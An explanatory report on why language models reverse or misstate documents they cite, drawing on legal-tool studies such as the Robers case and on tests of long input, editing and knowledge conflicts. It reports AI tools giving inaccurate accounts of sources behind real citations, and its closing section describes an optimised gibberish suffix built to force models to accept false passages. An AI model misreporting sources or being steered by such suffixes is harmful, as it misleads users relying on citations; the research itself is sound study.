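# Why language models reverse what long documents say, and how citations hide the error

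## What a reversed statement is, and how a model reads and cites a document

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Lawyers, doctors, students and officials use these models to answer questions about documents they don't have time to read in full. The answers often include citations so that readers can trace a sentence to its source. Sometimes a sentence states the opposite of what its cited document says.

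*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, includes one such answer about a US Supreme Court decision. The answer came from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a chatbot that answers legal questions from Westlaw's own database of cases and statutes.

Breyer (2014) sets out the facts in the Court's opinion in *Robers v. United States*. In 2005 Benjamin Robers submitted fraudulent loan applications, and two banks lent him about $470,000 to buy two houses. He failed to make the payments. The banks took title to the houses in 2006 and sold them over the next two years, in a falling market, for about $280,000. A federal statute made Robers repay what the banks had lost, less the value of "any part of the property" that had come back to them, measured on the day it came back. Robers argued that the property came back when the banks took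 the houses, which were then worth more than they later sold for, so he owed less. The Court disagreed because the banks had lost money, and none of it came back until they sold the houses and received money.

| Westlaw's tool, on a lender who receives the collateral | The Supreme Court's opinion |
|---|---|
| "this is considered a return of 'any part' of the loan money" | "The statutory provision refers to the money lost, not to the collateral received." |

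The tool cited *Robers* as the case that established its version of the rule. A lawyer who relied on the answer would value the houses as of the wrong date and ask the court for the wrong amount.

### Reversal and unsupported claim

Suppose an answer attributes a claim c to a document D. D supports c if a careful reader who accepted everything D's author asserts would conclude that c is true. The claim is a reversal if D supports not-c, and unsupported if D supports neither. The *Robers* answer is a reversal. If the tool had written that the banks hired an appraiser before they sold the houses, the claim would be unsupported, because the opinion contains nothing for or against it.

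Breyer's opinion contains a sentence very close to the tool's, but it appears where he sets out Robers' argument in order to reject it. Breyer doesn't assert it himself, so the opinion doesn't support the tool's statement.

A reversed statement contradicts its source, but it can still be true if the source is wrong. For example, a model might correctly state a hospital's new guideline but cite the old one, which gave the opposite rule. Magesh and colleagues distinguish "correctness", whether the answer is accurate and relevant, from "groundedness", whether its citations lead to valid and relevant authority.

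Published error rates rarely follow these definitions. In that study, "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false output, means any answer that contains a false statement or falsely claims a source's support. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, found that the retrieved documents did not support 8–29% of the claims in generated answers. That figure does not show how many of those claims were reversals.

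### Where reversal stands among citation failures

The crudest failure is citing a source that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of rulings on such filings, lists *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* among the invented decisions.

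The next kind of citation error is citing a real source that has nothing to do with the claim. Magesh and colleagues give a made-up example in which an answer correctly affirms a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about warnings to criminal suspects.

A citation can also lead to a relevant source that doesn't support the sentence. Lexis+ AI, the rival tool from LexisNexis, cited a Nevada district court's decision on lawyers' fees for a rule about when appeals courts may change a fee award. The decision recites the standard trial courts use to grant fees and doesn't contain the rule about appeals.

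In a reversal, the model cites a real source that settles the question, but states the opposite of what the source says. Looking up the citation would expose an invented case, but it doesn't expose a reversal, because the source exists and covers the right subject. A reader has to open the source and understand it to find the error, which is why Magesh and colleagues judge a misused real source potentially more dangerous than an invented one.

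These failures have no agreed set of names, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) acknowledges. It adds that courts tend to recognize the more obvious kinds, fake cases and fake quotations. Charlotin, who had collected 1,455 cases by May 17, 2026, sorts errors into fabricated material, false quotes and misrepresented material. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quote and seven misrepresentations in the case law cited. A "misrepresented" source may lack the claimed rule or contradict it.

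The Stanford study's labels have the same limit, and they can also mislead anyone who compares papers. "Misgrounded" covers every cited source that fails to support its sentence, whatever the reason. "Ungrounded" means that at least one key statement in the answer has no citation, even if others do. The graders also judged groundedness only for answers they had already found correct. A reversal like the one in *Robers* misstates the law, so graders would label the answer "incorrect" and not label its citation.

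### From document to answer

A model "reads" a document by performing a calculation, and the steps of that calculation show how small the difference is between a faithful sentence and a reversed one.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. "Not" is usually a single token, so the difference between Robers' position and the Court's can be one token among a few thousand.

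The document's tokens then go into one sequence with the user's question and any instructions from the tool's maker. This sequence is the context, the text the model has to work from. The model adds its answer to the same sequence as it writes. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in. If a document is too long to fit, software has to shorten it or select parts of it.

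The user's question is part of the model's context, which may partly explain the *Robers* answer. The question presented to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* was whether a defendant returns "any part" of "the loan money" by giving the lenders the collateral. The tool's sentence uses the same words, but Breyer's opinion never uses the phrase "loan money". According to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the Stanford study's preprint, thirty of the test queries were slightly rephrased versions of questions put to the Supreme Court. So the tool's answer looks much like the user's question turned into a statement, with a yes where the Court had said no. This is an inference from the wording, and the study does not trace the answer to a particular query.

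Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers that represents it in its surroundings. To update the list for one token, the model compares that token with the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and mixes in their information in proportion. Researchers call this operation attention. In its standard form, the weight that token i gives to token j is

exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

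where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and the sum runs over every token m up to and including i. The weights add up to one, and the model repeats the operation through many layers. Attention has to tie "not" to the verb it cancels, and "in his view" to the argument that follows it. A plain text carries no hidden label that marks one sentence as the Court's and another as the defendant's.

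The last step is next-token prediction. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Suppose an answer so far reads "receiving the collateral is". If the next token is "considered", the sentence will probably state Robers' argument; if it is "not", the Court's holding. The model predicts the rest from whichever token was chosen, and the sentence is fluent either way. This process doesn't compare the finished sentence with the document unless the tool's builders add a step that does. Many recent models generate working before the answer, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake, but they generate that working by the same process.

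The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that a program adjusts during training on an enormous body of text until the predictions improve. Training also leaves the model able to state many things without a document. This is its trained knowledge, which the research literature calls parametric knowledge. A user cannot switch it off by supplying a document, because the parameters that store what the model learned about restitution law also process the opinion.

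### The whole document or selected passages

A user can easily fit all of *Robers* into the context of a current model, but not a legal database or a large private collection. Google's *Frequently asked questions* for NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, gives a limit of 50 sources per notebook and 500,000 words per source, or 25 million words per notebook. When a notebook holds many sources, NotebookLM retrieves the information most relevant to the question and bases its response on it.

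This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation. A system first searches for passages, and a model then writes an answer from them. The search may match keywords, and it may also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Magesh and colleagues compare the method to an open-book exam. If a model with no documents is asked for the year of an obscure case, it may produce a plausible year from what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system first looks up the case and puts the record into the model's context.

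The two set-ups can produce reversals for different reasons. If the whole document is in the context, so is the sentence that settles the question, and a reversed answer means that the model mishandled text it had. With retrieval, that sentence may be missing from the context. Robers' argument and the Court's rejection of it share most of their vocabulary, so a similarity search may not rank the rejection above the argument. If the search returned only the paragraph with the argument, a model could report that paragraph accurately and still reverse what the document says.

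Nobody outside the company can tell which of these happened in *Robers*, because the legal tools in the Stanford study list the documents they retrieved but don't show exactly which pieces of text went to the model.

### What a reader can check

Citations come in three common forms, and they differ in how much they let a reader check without further work.

A link to a document lets the reader confirm that the source exists and roughly what it is about. The reader still has to search through the document to learn whether it supports the sentence. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it answered with a real case that another judge had decided. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*,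 a California case from May 2025, lawyers who had to explain a faulty filing said they had used Lexis+ AI and quoted LexisNexis's promise. Charlotin records one fabricated and two misrepresented authorities in the filing.

A pointer to a passage directs the reader to a particular paragraph or page, like the page number lawyers add to a case citation. If it leads to the Court's holding, anyone who reads the passage will see that the tool's sentence reverses it. A pointer to the paragraph on Robers' argument, however, would seem to confirm the error. Some citations still take the weaker form of citing only the whole source, as NotebookLM does when a source is very short.

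A verbatim quotation puts the source's own words next to the claim. A reader or a simple text search can confirm that the words occur in the document, which exposes an invented quotation. This check can't confirm that the author meant them. For example, the *Robers* opinion contains the statement that part of the property was "returned" to the banks "when they took title to the ...". That sentence opens with "In his view" and gives the view of the man who lost the case. If the quotation leaves out the opening words, it is still accurate, but it appears to prove the tool right.

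## How often models contradict the documents they are given, and what length changes

Most published error rates combine reversals with other errors, but two papers count reversals separately. In one, about 1.5% of summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative text positive. In the other, contradictions made up between 5% and 22% of the evidence errors in models' written reasoning, depending on how the errors are classified. Neither figure measures how often a current model reverses a document in an ordinary answer. The studies of the newest models and the longest inputs count broader kinds of errors, so they are better evidence of how errors grow with length than of how many errors are reversals.

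### Answers and summaries

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on a task a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Their five questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a request for details from particular court cases. The summer 2025 versions of the tools answered each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT was not tested on the largest set because it accepted at most 100 files. One author then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

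Twelve of the 40 answers, or 30%, contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper's methods section lists ten answers from ChatGPT and its results section lists 15, and the number from Gemini changes accordingly, but both models' rates are 40% either way.

These rates are per answer and rest on very few answers. NotebookLM made errors in two of 15, with a standard 95% interval of about 4% to 38%, so its advantage over the other two could be partly luck. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional and don't claim precise rates.

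The paper also doesn't count reversals separately, and most of its examples are unsupported claims. The tools described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that. ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, an idea absent from the source it cited. The other common fault was stating an opinion as fact without saying who held it, as happened with a senator's view of TikTok's dangers at a hearing. If the document goes on to reject the opinion, as the Supreme Court rejected Robers' argument, stating it as fact reverses what the document says. The 30% may therefore include some reversals, but the paper doesn't show how many.

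Summaries of opinions allow a more direct test of whether models reverse a text's meaning, because a summary of a favorable review should also be favorable. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, each at most 4,000 tokens long. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral.

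The percentages differ between versions of this paper. In the second version, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the four models and both kinds of text. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, which occurred in 9–13% of summaries. Complete flips between positive and negative occurred in 0.1–0.8% of interview summaries and 1.6–4.0% of review summaries, depending on the model, and averaged about 1.5% across all models and texts.

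Even a complete flip of tone doesn't mean that a summary has reversed a statement. A summary can turn a mixed review into a glowing one by leaving out the complaints, without saying anything false. It can also keep a reviewer's gloomy tone but claim that the battery lasts all day when the review complains that it dies by noon. The models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open ones, were also weak by current standards. The paper's much larger figure of 57% for hallucination comes from a separate task, in which the models had to judge whether news from after their training was true, with no document to work from.

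### Contradictions in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step makes claims that a reader can check against the document. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collects such steps from ten models, which answered questions from supplied passages and cited the passages as they reasoned. Half of the question sets required the models to link facts across several Wikipedia passages. The other half came from exams such as the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and required deductions from one short text. Pham and colleagues call a step faithful if every claim in it is supported by the passages or follows logically from them.

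The researchers had a model criticize the steps in its own words, and it marked over 30,000 as unfaithful. Software grouped similar criticisms, and the researchers merged the groups into eight categories, four for the Wikipedia questions and four for the exams. One Wikipedia category, "Contradiction", is for a step that "directly opposes an explicit statement in the context". Contradictions made up 5.4% of the errors on those questions when Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B wrote the criticisms, and 6.1% when Google's Gemma-4-31B did. Claims that no passage supported made up about 40%.

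"Confusion" was the largest or nearly the largest category, at 44–47%. It covers steps that attach a fact to the wrong person or turn a relationship around. If a passage states that Anna is Boris's mother and the model writes that Boris is Anna's father, Pham and colleagues would classify the error as Confusion. It is also a reversal, because the passage supports the opposite of what the model wrote. The 5–6% figure therefore undercounts the kind of reversals this report is about.

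The 5.4% figure also fits poorly with the paper's list of the groups that the software found. One group alone, "Direct Context Contradiction", contains about 3,400 errors, or about 22% of the roughly 15,000 that remain in the sorted data after removing the faulty deductions. Contradictions are a minority of evidence errors on either count, but their share depends heavily on how the errors are sorted.

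The exam questions produced a category called "Reversed Reasoning", which is less related to this subject than its name suggests. In a typical case, the model treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. For example, a text states that everyone who passes the exam gets a license, and the model concludes that everyone with a license passed the exam. That conclusion is usually unsupported, because the text leaves open whether there is another way to get a license.

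For the test, people labeled 2,044 steps from 437 chains of reasoning and judged 29–49% of the steps unfaithful, depending on the question set. Users would see errors less often, because Pham and colleagues made the test hard by picking chains on which three judging models had disagreed. The comparison between models is more informative. Three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8% unfaithful steps, and five with 7 to 14 billion averaged 43.7%.

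Of the chains with an unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. A test that grades only final answers misses these errors, and training that rewards only final answers can make them more frequent. Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way. Its score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1 out of 100, but its faithfulness score, based on one judging model's ratings of the steps, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. When they also rewarded faithful steps, the faithfulness score rose to 74.6. Larger models showed smaller changes.

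### Damage to documents during editing

A model that edits a document also has to reproduce the parts it was not asked to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well models do this, including the best proprietary models of early 2026. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation.

Each task consists of an edit and its inverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one chronological ledger in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure damage by comparing the two ledgers, without anyone writing a reference answer. For each field, they wrote a program that extracts a document's content and compares it piece by piece. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter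 to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The documents were a few thousand tokens long, and the models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the task didn't require. After the first round trip, the three best models scored between 94 and 97 out of 100. After the tenth, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5. These three lost about 25% on average, compared with 50% for all 19 models. GPT-4o, released well over a year before GPT 5.4, ended at 14.7, so models have improved quickly at this task.

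This 25% is a loss of similarity across a whole file, not the share of statements that became false. Laban and colleagues didn't count reversals, but they did separate missing content from altered content. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but altered it. Alteration is closer to contradiction. For example, if a $500 payment in a ledger becomes $50, the new entry is incompatible with the original.

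The losses also came suddenly. Between rounds of nearly perfect copying, a model would lose ten points or more in a single round trip, and these drops account for about 80% of all the damage. GPT 5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. A user who finds no errors in the first few edits still knows little about the later ones. Losses also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

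This kind of damage can make a citation useless for catching the error. A model that later answers questions from the edited copy can quote that copy accurately and still state the opposite of what the original says.

### Longer input

Testing models on very long inputs requires known answers to many questions about a large collection of documents. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes RIKER, a method that creates the facts before the documents. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as landlords, tenants, rents, dates and the clauses that each lease contains or lacks. It then writes the leases from templates in several styles. The questions and answers come from the database, and some require adding figures, such as the total rent one landlord collects in a given month.

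This lets a program score the answers without a human or a second model as judge. New collections are easy to generate, so models can be tested on documents they can't have memorized in training. However, leases built from templates are tidier than real ones. Roig argues that a system that fails on such documents will also fail on real ones, but doesn't claim that success on them carries over to real leases.

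Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models processed 172 billion tokens in total. Inputs were 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, the longest equivalent to a very thick book. Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

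The study's main measure of error is fabrication. Some questions ask about a person or company that appears in no document, or about a detail that a particular lease leaves out. A model fabricates if it answers such a question instead of saying that the information isn't there. A fabricated answer is an unsupported claim, so the fabrication rates don't measure reversals.

The lowest rate for any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the lowest rate at the first two lengths but wasn't tested at 200,000, so these figures don't show how one model declines. Roig tested 26 models at 128,000 tokens but only 11 at 200,000, because the others couldn't accept inputs that long. It is fairer to compare the 11 models tested at every length. The table shows the medians for these 11 and the results for five of them, each at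 the temperature at which it fabricated least.

| Fabricated answers (%) | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| Median of all 11 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 |

The median fabrication rate barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at greater length. Individual models differed widely. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next fabricated about equally often on the shortest input, but on the longest, GLM 4.6 did so almost seven times as often as Qwen3 Next. A model's result on a short input, or the length its maker advertises, poorly predicts how it will behave near its limit.

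RIKER's ordinary questions come closer to measuring reversals. If a lease states the rent and the model gives a different amount, its answer contradicts the lease. On questions that a single document answers, Qwen3 Coder 480B's error rate rose from about 7% at 32,000 tokens to 18% at 200,000, and GLM 4.6's rose from about 5% to 42%. The error rate counts every wrong response, including failures to answer, so it is an upper limit on the rate of contradictions.

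A model that rarely fabricates may still often misstate what a document does contain, and vice versa. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly on the shortest input, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5%. Fabrication scores alone may therefore be little help in choosing a model that rarely misstates documents.

Roig tested no proprietary models, and nobody has yet replicated the results with a different method. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues tested a proprietary model, GPT 5.4, with and without related material that the task didn't require. Removing that material raised the model's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. The edits and the document that the model had to write out were the same in both cases, so the extra input caused the lower score. After one round trip, the difference was only 0.4 points.

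The attention formula suggests one reason why extra input might hurt. Because the weights add up to one, every added token competes for a share. Suppose the score of one decisive token, q · k / √d in the formula, exceeds the score of every other token by 10. With n tokens in the context, its weight is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

which comes to 41% for 32,000 tokens, 15% for 128,000 and 10% for 200,000. Real models compute many sets of weights in every layer, and training can teach them to separate relevant tokens more sharply. The calculation therefore can't predict an error rate, and it doesn't explain why GLM 4.6 collapsed when Qwen3 Next didn't.

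Models can also make errors when the input is short. In the TikTok test, the most specific question was about two particular documents. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors on it with every set they received, including the set of ten documents.

### The position of the passage

Models may also find a passage harder to use in some positions than in others, even if the input stays the same length. Wan, Vig and colleagues tested this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2025), using summaries of several documents or of one article cut into sections. They used models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

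Wan and colleagues first had to separate errors from omissions, because a summary that barely mentions a document isn't wrong about it. They therefore compared each sentence of a summary with every document and matched it to the one that supported it best. Under this rule, a summary with one correct sentence about each of five documents gets a perfect score. If they had scored the whole summary against each document in turn, it would have looked 80% wrong every time.

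In four of the six collections, most models were less faithful to the documents in the middle than to the first and last. In SummHay, a collection of 100 documents and about 88,000 words, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did worse on the middle documents, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

Documents in the middle might simply be harder to summarize, so the researchers also moved the most important documents to the beginning, the middle or the end, had GPT-4o summarize each version, and scored the summaries.

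| Faithfulness score of GPT-4o's summaries (%) | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical articles | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News stories (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Short scientific texts (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

This experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the first. The middle was the worst place in two collections and narrowly the best in two others. The only very large effect appeared in SummHay, the longest input, where summaries scored 22 points higher with the important documents at the end than at the beginning. Wan and colleagues suggest that models shift their focus toward the end as the input grows. That would also explain why, when they added documents one at a time, summaries of scientific and medical articles became less faithful at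 first and then recovered, while summaries of news stories mostly improved.

Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. In the two collections in the table's third and fourth rows, the documents were originally in random order, yet that order scored about two points higher than any of the three deliberate ones, which looks like noise. The scores also come from MiniCheck, an entailment checker (a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim). When Wan and colleagues compared it with human judgments of long summaries, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 63.3%. Guessing would score 50%. MiniCheck also answers only yes or no, so the scores don't distinguish contradicted sentences from unsupported ones.

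Where a passage appears in a document can affect how much a summary emphasizes it, without making any sentence in the summary false. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each third. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. If a review opens with praise and ends in criticism, such a summary could give the opposite impression from the full review.

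Telling a model which part of the input to focus on helped a little. GPT-4o's summaries often improved for documents at the beginning or end when the prompt asked it to focus there, but it followed requests to focus on the middle less reliably. More elaborate procedures, such as summarizing each document separately and then merging the summaries, made the final summaries less faithful.

### Longer output

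A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, even if its last sentence is as reliable as its first. Suppose that each sentence has a 1% chance of reversing the document, independently of the others. An answer of five sentences then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one reversal, and an answer of 50 sentences has about a 39% chance. Anyone who compares error rates per answer therefore has to account for answer length.

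In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answers. In the TikTok test, answers with errors averaged four errors each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. One plausible reason is that an early mistake stays in the context and the model builds on it in later sentences. If that is common, the ends of long answers should be less reliable than their beginnings. A proper test would keep the document fixed, ask for answers of different lengths, and check every sentence for errors.

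In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 documents of increasing size to edit. Its score after 20 edits fell from 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens to 59.9 for documents of 10,000. But the model had to read the whole document and write it out again, so input and output grew together, and either could have caused the decline.

Another experiment by Laban and colleagues partly separates the effects of reading more and writing more. They gave the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so that a model could change one part of a document without rewriting the rest. GPT 5.4 then wrote about 40% fewer tokens but read about twice as many, and its final score dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The other three models tested also did worse with tools. Writing less didn't compensate for reading more, although the tools also changed how the models worked. The tools were basic,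 and better ones might give a different result.

In Roig's tests, some models also repeated themselves until they reached the output limit, which a reader would notice at once, unlike a reversed sentence. With 200,000 tokens of input, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its responses at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token, and in 0.05% at temperature one.

Repeated rewriting is harder to notice and does more harm, because each edit builds on the errors of the one before. Every additional 1,000 tokens in the document lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 and was still declining.

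## When trained knowledge overrides the text, and why the result sounds certain

Length can't be the only cause of reversals, because models also contradict passages only a few sentences long. Another cause is a knowledge conflict, in which the document contradicts what the model learned in training. The model reverses the document if it answers from its trained knowledge and attributes that answer to the document.

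Current models usually follow a document that makes one plain statement, even a false one. They follow it less often when it contradicts a well-known fact, when they have already given a different answer, or when its claim is implausible.

### Experiments with altered passages

When a document agrees with a model's trained knowledge, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used, so researchers alter the document. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the passage. In one case they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so the passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. A model that still answers "Germany" is giving the historically correct answer instead of the one in the passage.

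The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then measured how often it kept the original answer (p_o) and how often it gave the substitute (p_s), and combined the two in a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The tests used versions of T5, an early Google model, trained to answer questions from passages. A model trained on search queries kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Many of the other answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, perhaps partly because the swaps had damaged the text. Human graders found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

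Xie and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), using fluent, well-written false passages. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Jeripity Venkata reports that Xie's models followed a single false passage about 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the coherence of the text. The two studies being compared also used very different models, so coherence may not explain all of it. The 96% figure may also be inaccurate, because the same summary gives 47% for the models of Longpre and colleagues, which matches neither of the two main figures they reported.

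In a new experiment, Jeripity Venkata also tested five models on 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The questions were split into three equal groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Four of the five models gave the false answer to 94–100% of the questions in every group. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, gave it for 95% of the obscure subjects but only 72% of the famous ones.

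These "documents" were one sentence long. Without them, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so on many questions they hadn't learned a correct answer that could conflict with the sentence. The questions also didn't mention the document, so a model that answered from trained knowledge wasn't misreporting what the document said.

In a second version of the test, which comes closer to measuring reversals, Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from the document, and all of them gave the document's false answer essentially every time. When the text is one plain sentence and the instruction is clear, reversals hardly ever occur.

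### When models stop following the text

Two other versions of the experiment produced lower rates. In one, the model first answered the question without help, then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

| False answers on the most famous subjects (%) | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
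|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 27.3 |

The middle column resembles a common situation in which a user asks a chatbot a question, gets an answer and then uploads a document. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the earlier answer lowered the rate by about 27 points on famous subjects but only about 5 points on obscure ones. The earlier answer is part of the context, so some of the drop may come from the model repeating its own words. But repetition alone wouldn't explain why the drop was much larger for famous subjects, so trained knowledge probably contributes. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, which partly explains its low figure. The last column is based on only 33 questions per model.

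A long document can create the same competition by itself if it sets out a familiar view before rejecting it. Jeripity Venkata reports Xie and colleagues' finding that when passages disagree, models are more likely to follow the one that matches their trained knowledge. A judgment that describes a familiar but losing argument at length gives the model such a passage, which it can then cite. This is an inference from experiments on short passages, and nobody has shown that it happened with *Robers*.

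The wording of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false statements to 16 open models in 19 styles. The models accepted commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority more often than average. They accepted reported beliefs, questions and weak claims such as "might be" less often. Such caution is sensible when a user repeats someone else's opinion, but careful scientific papers also write "might", and a summary should still report their conclusions.

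Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models accepted fewer of these statements than smaller ones did, while the Qwen3 models showed no such trend. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), an overview of one research group's work, reports that larger models on average make better use of the context, so the Llama and Gemma results are not enough to conclude that larger models are worse at using documents.

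Augenstein also reports that models are less faithful to long contexts, and that a document changes a model's answer less easily when the fact changes regularly. That is unfortunate, since people often supply a document because an official or a guideline has changed.

But the same overview warns against using laboratory rates to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. When the group used documents retrieved from the web, knowledge conflicts were rare, and models disregarded the text less often than tests with invented passages had suggested.

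### The BBC and macOS

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on longer passages and found much more resistance to the text's claims. One passage states that the BBC develops macOS, Apple's computer operating system, and praises what the broadcaster's expertise has brought to it. Asked who develops macOS, Llama 3.1 8B answered Apple and called the passage's claim a mistake.

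In one test, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters received about 5,900 passages containing false answers. Llama gave the passage's false answer in 46% of cases, Mistral in 54% and Gemma in 42%. These rates may be lower than those in *Three Regimes* because the models are smaller and older, or because many of the claims are absurd, such as Paris being in Asia.

The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Jeripity Venkata's software searched each answer for the competing names, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored answers containing both. Ho and colleagues had another model read each answer in full. When Llama rejected the passage, 98% of its answers still contained the false name, so a simple search would have counted them as acceptances. The problem can't have been that severe in *Three Regimes*, because its search found the false answer in only 6–12% of replies when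 Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were told to use their own knowledge.

Ho and colleagues then asked whether a change to the document alone could make a model follow it. They kept only passages that a model had rejected, 180 to 254 for each model, and added a suffix of 20 tokens to the end of the passage. The suffix began as the letter x repeated 20 times. A program then searched for tokens that made the passage's answer more likely, by minimizing

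L = −(1/m) Σ_j log P(t_j | passage, suffix, question, t_1 … t_{j−1})

where t_1 to t_m are the tokens of that answer. At each of 100 steps, the program estimated which replacements would lower L, tried 512 of them and kept the best. The finished suffixes look like gibberish, with fragments of words and computer code.

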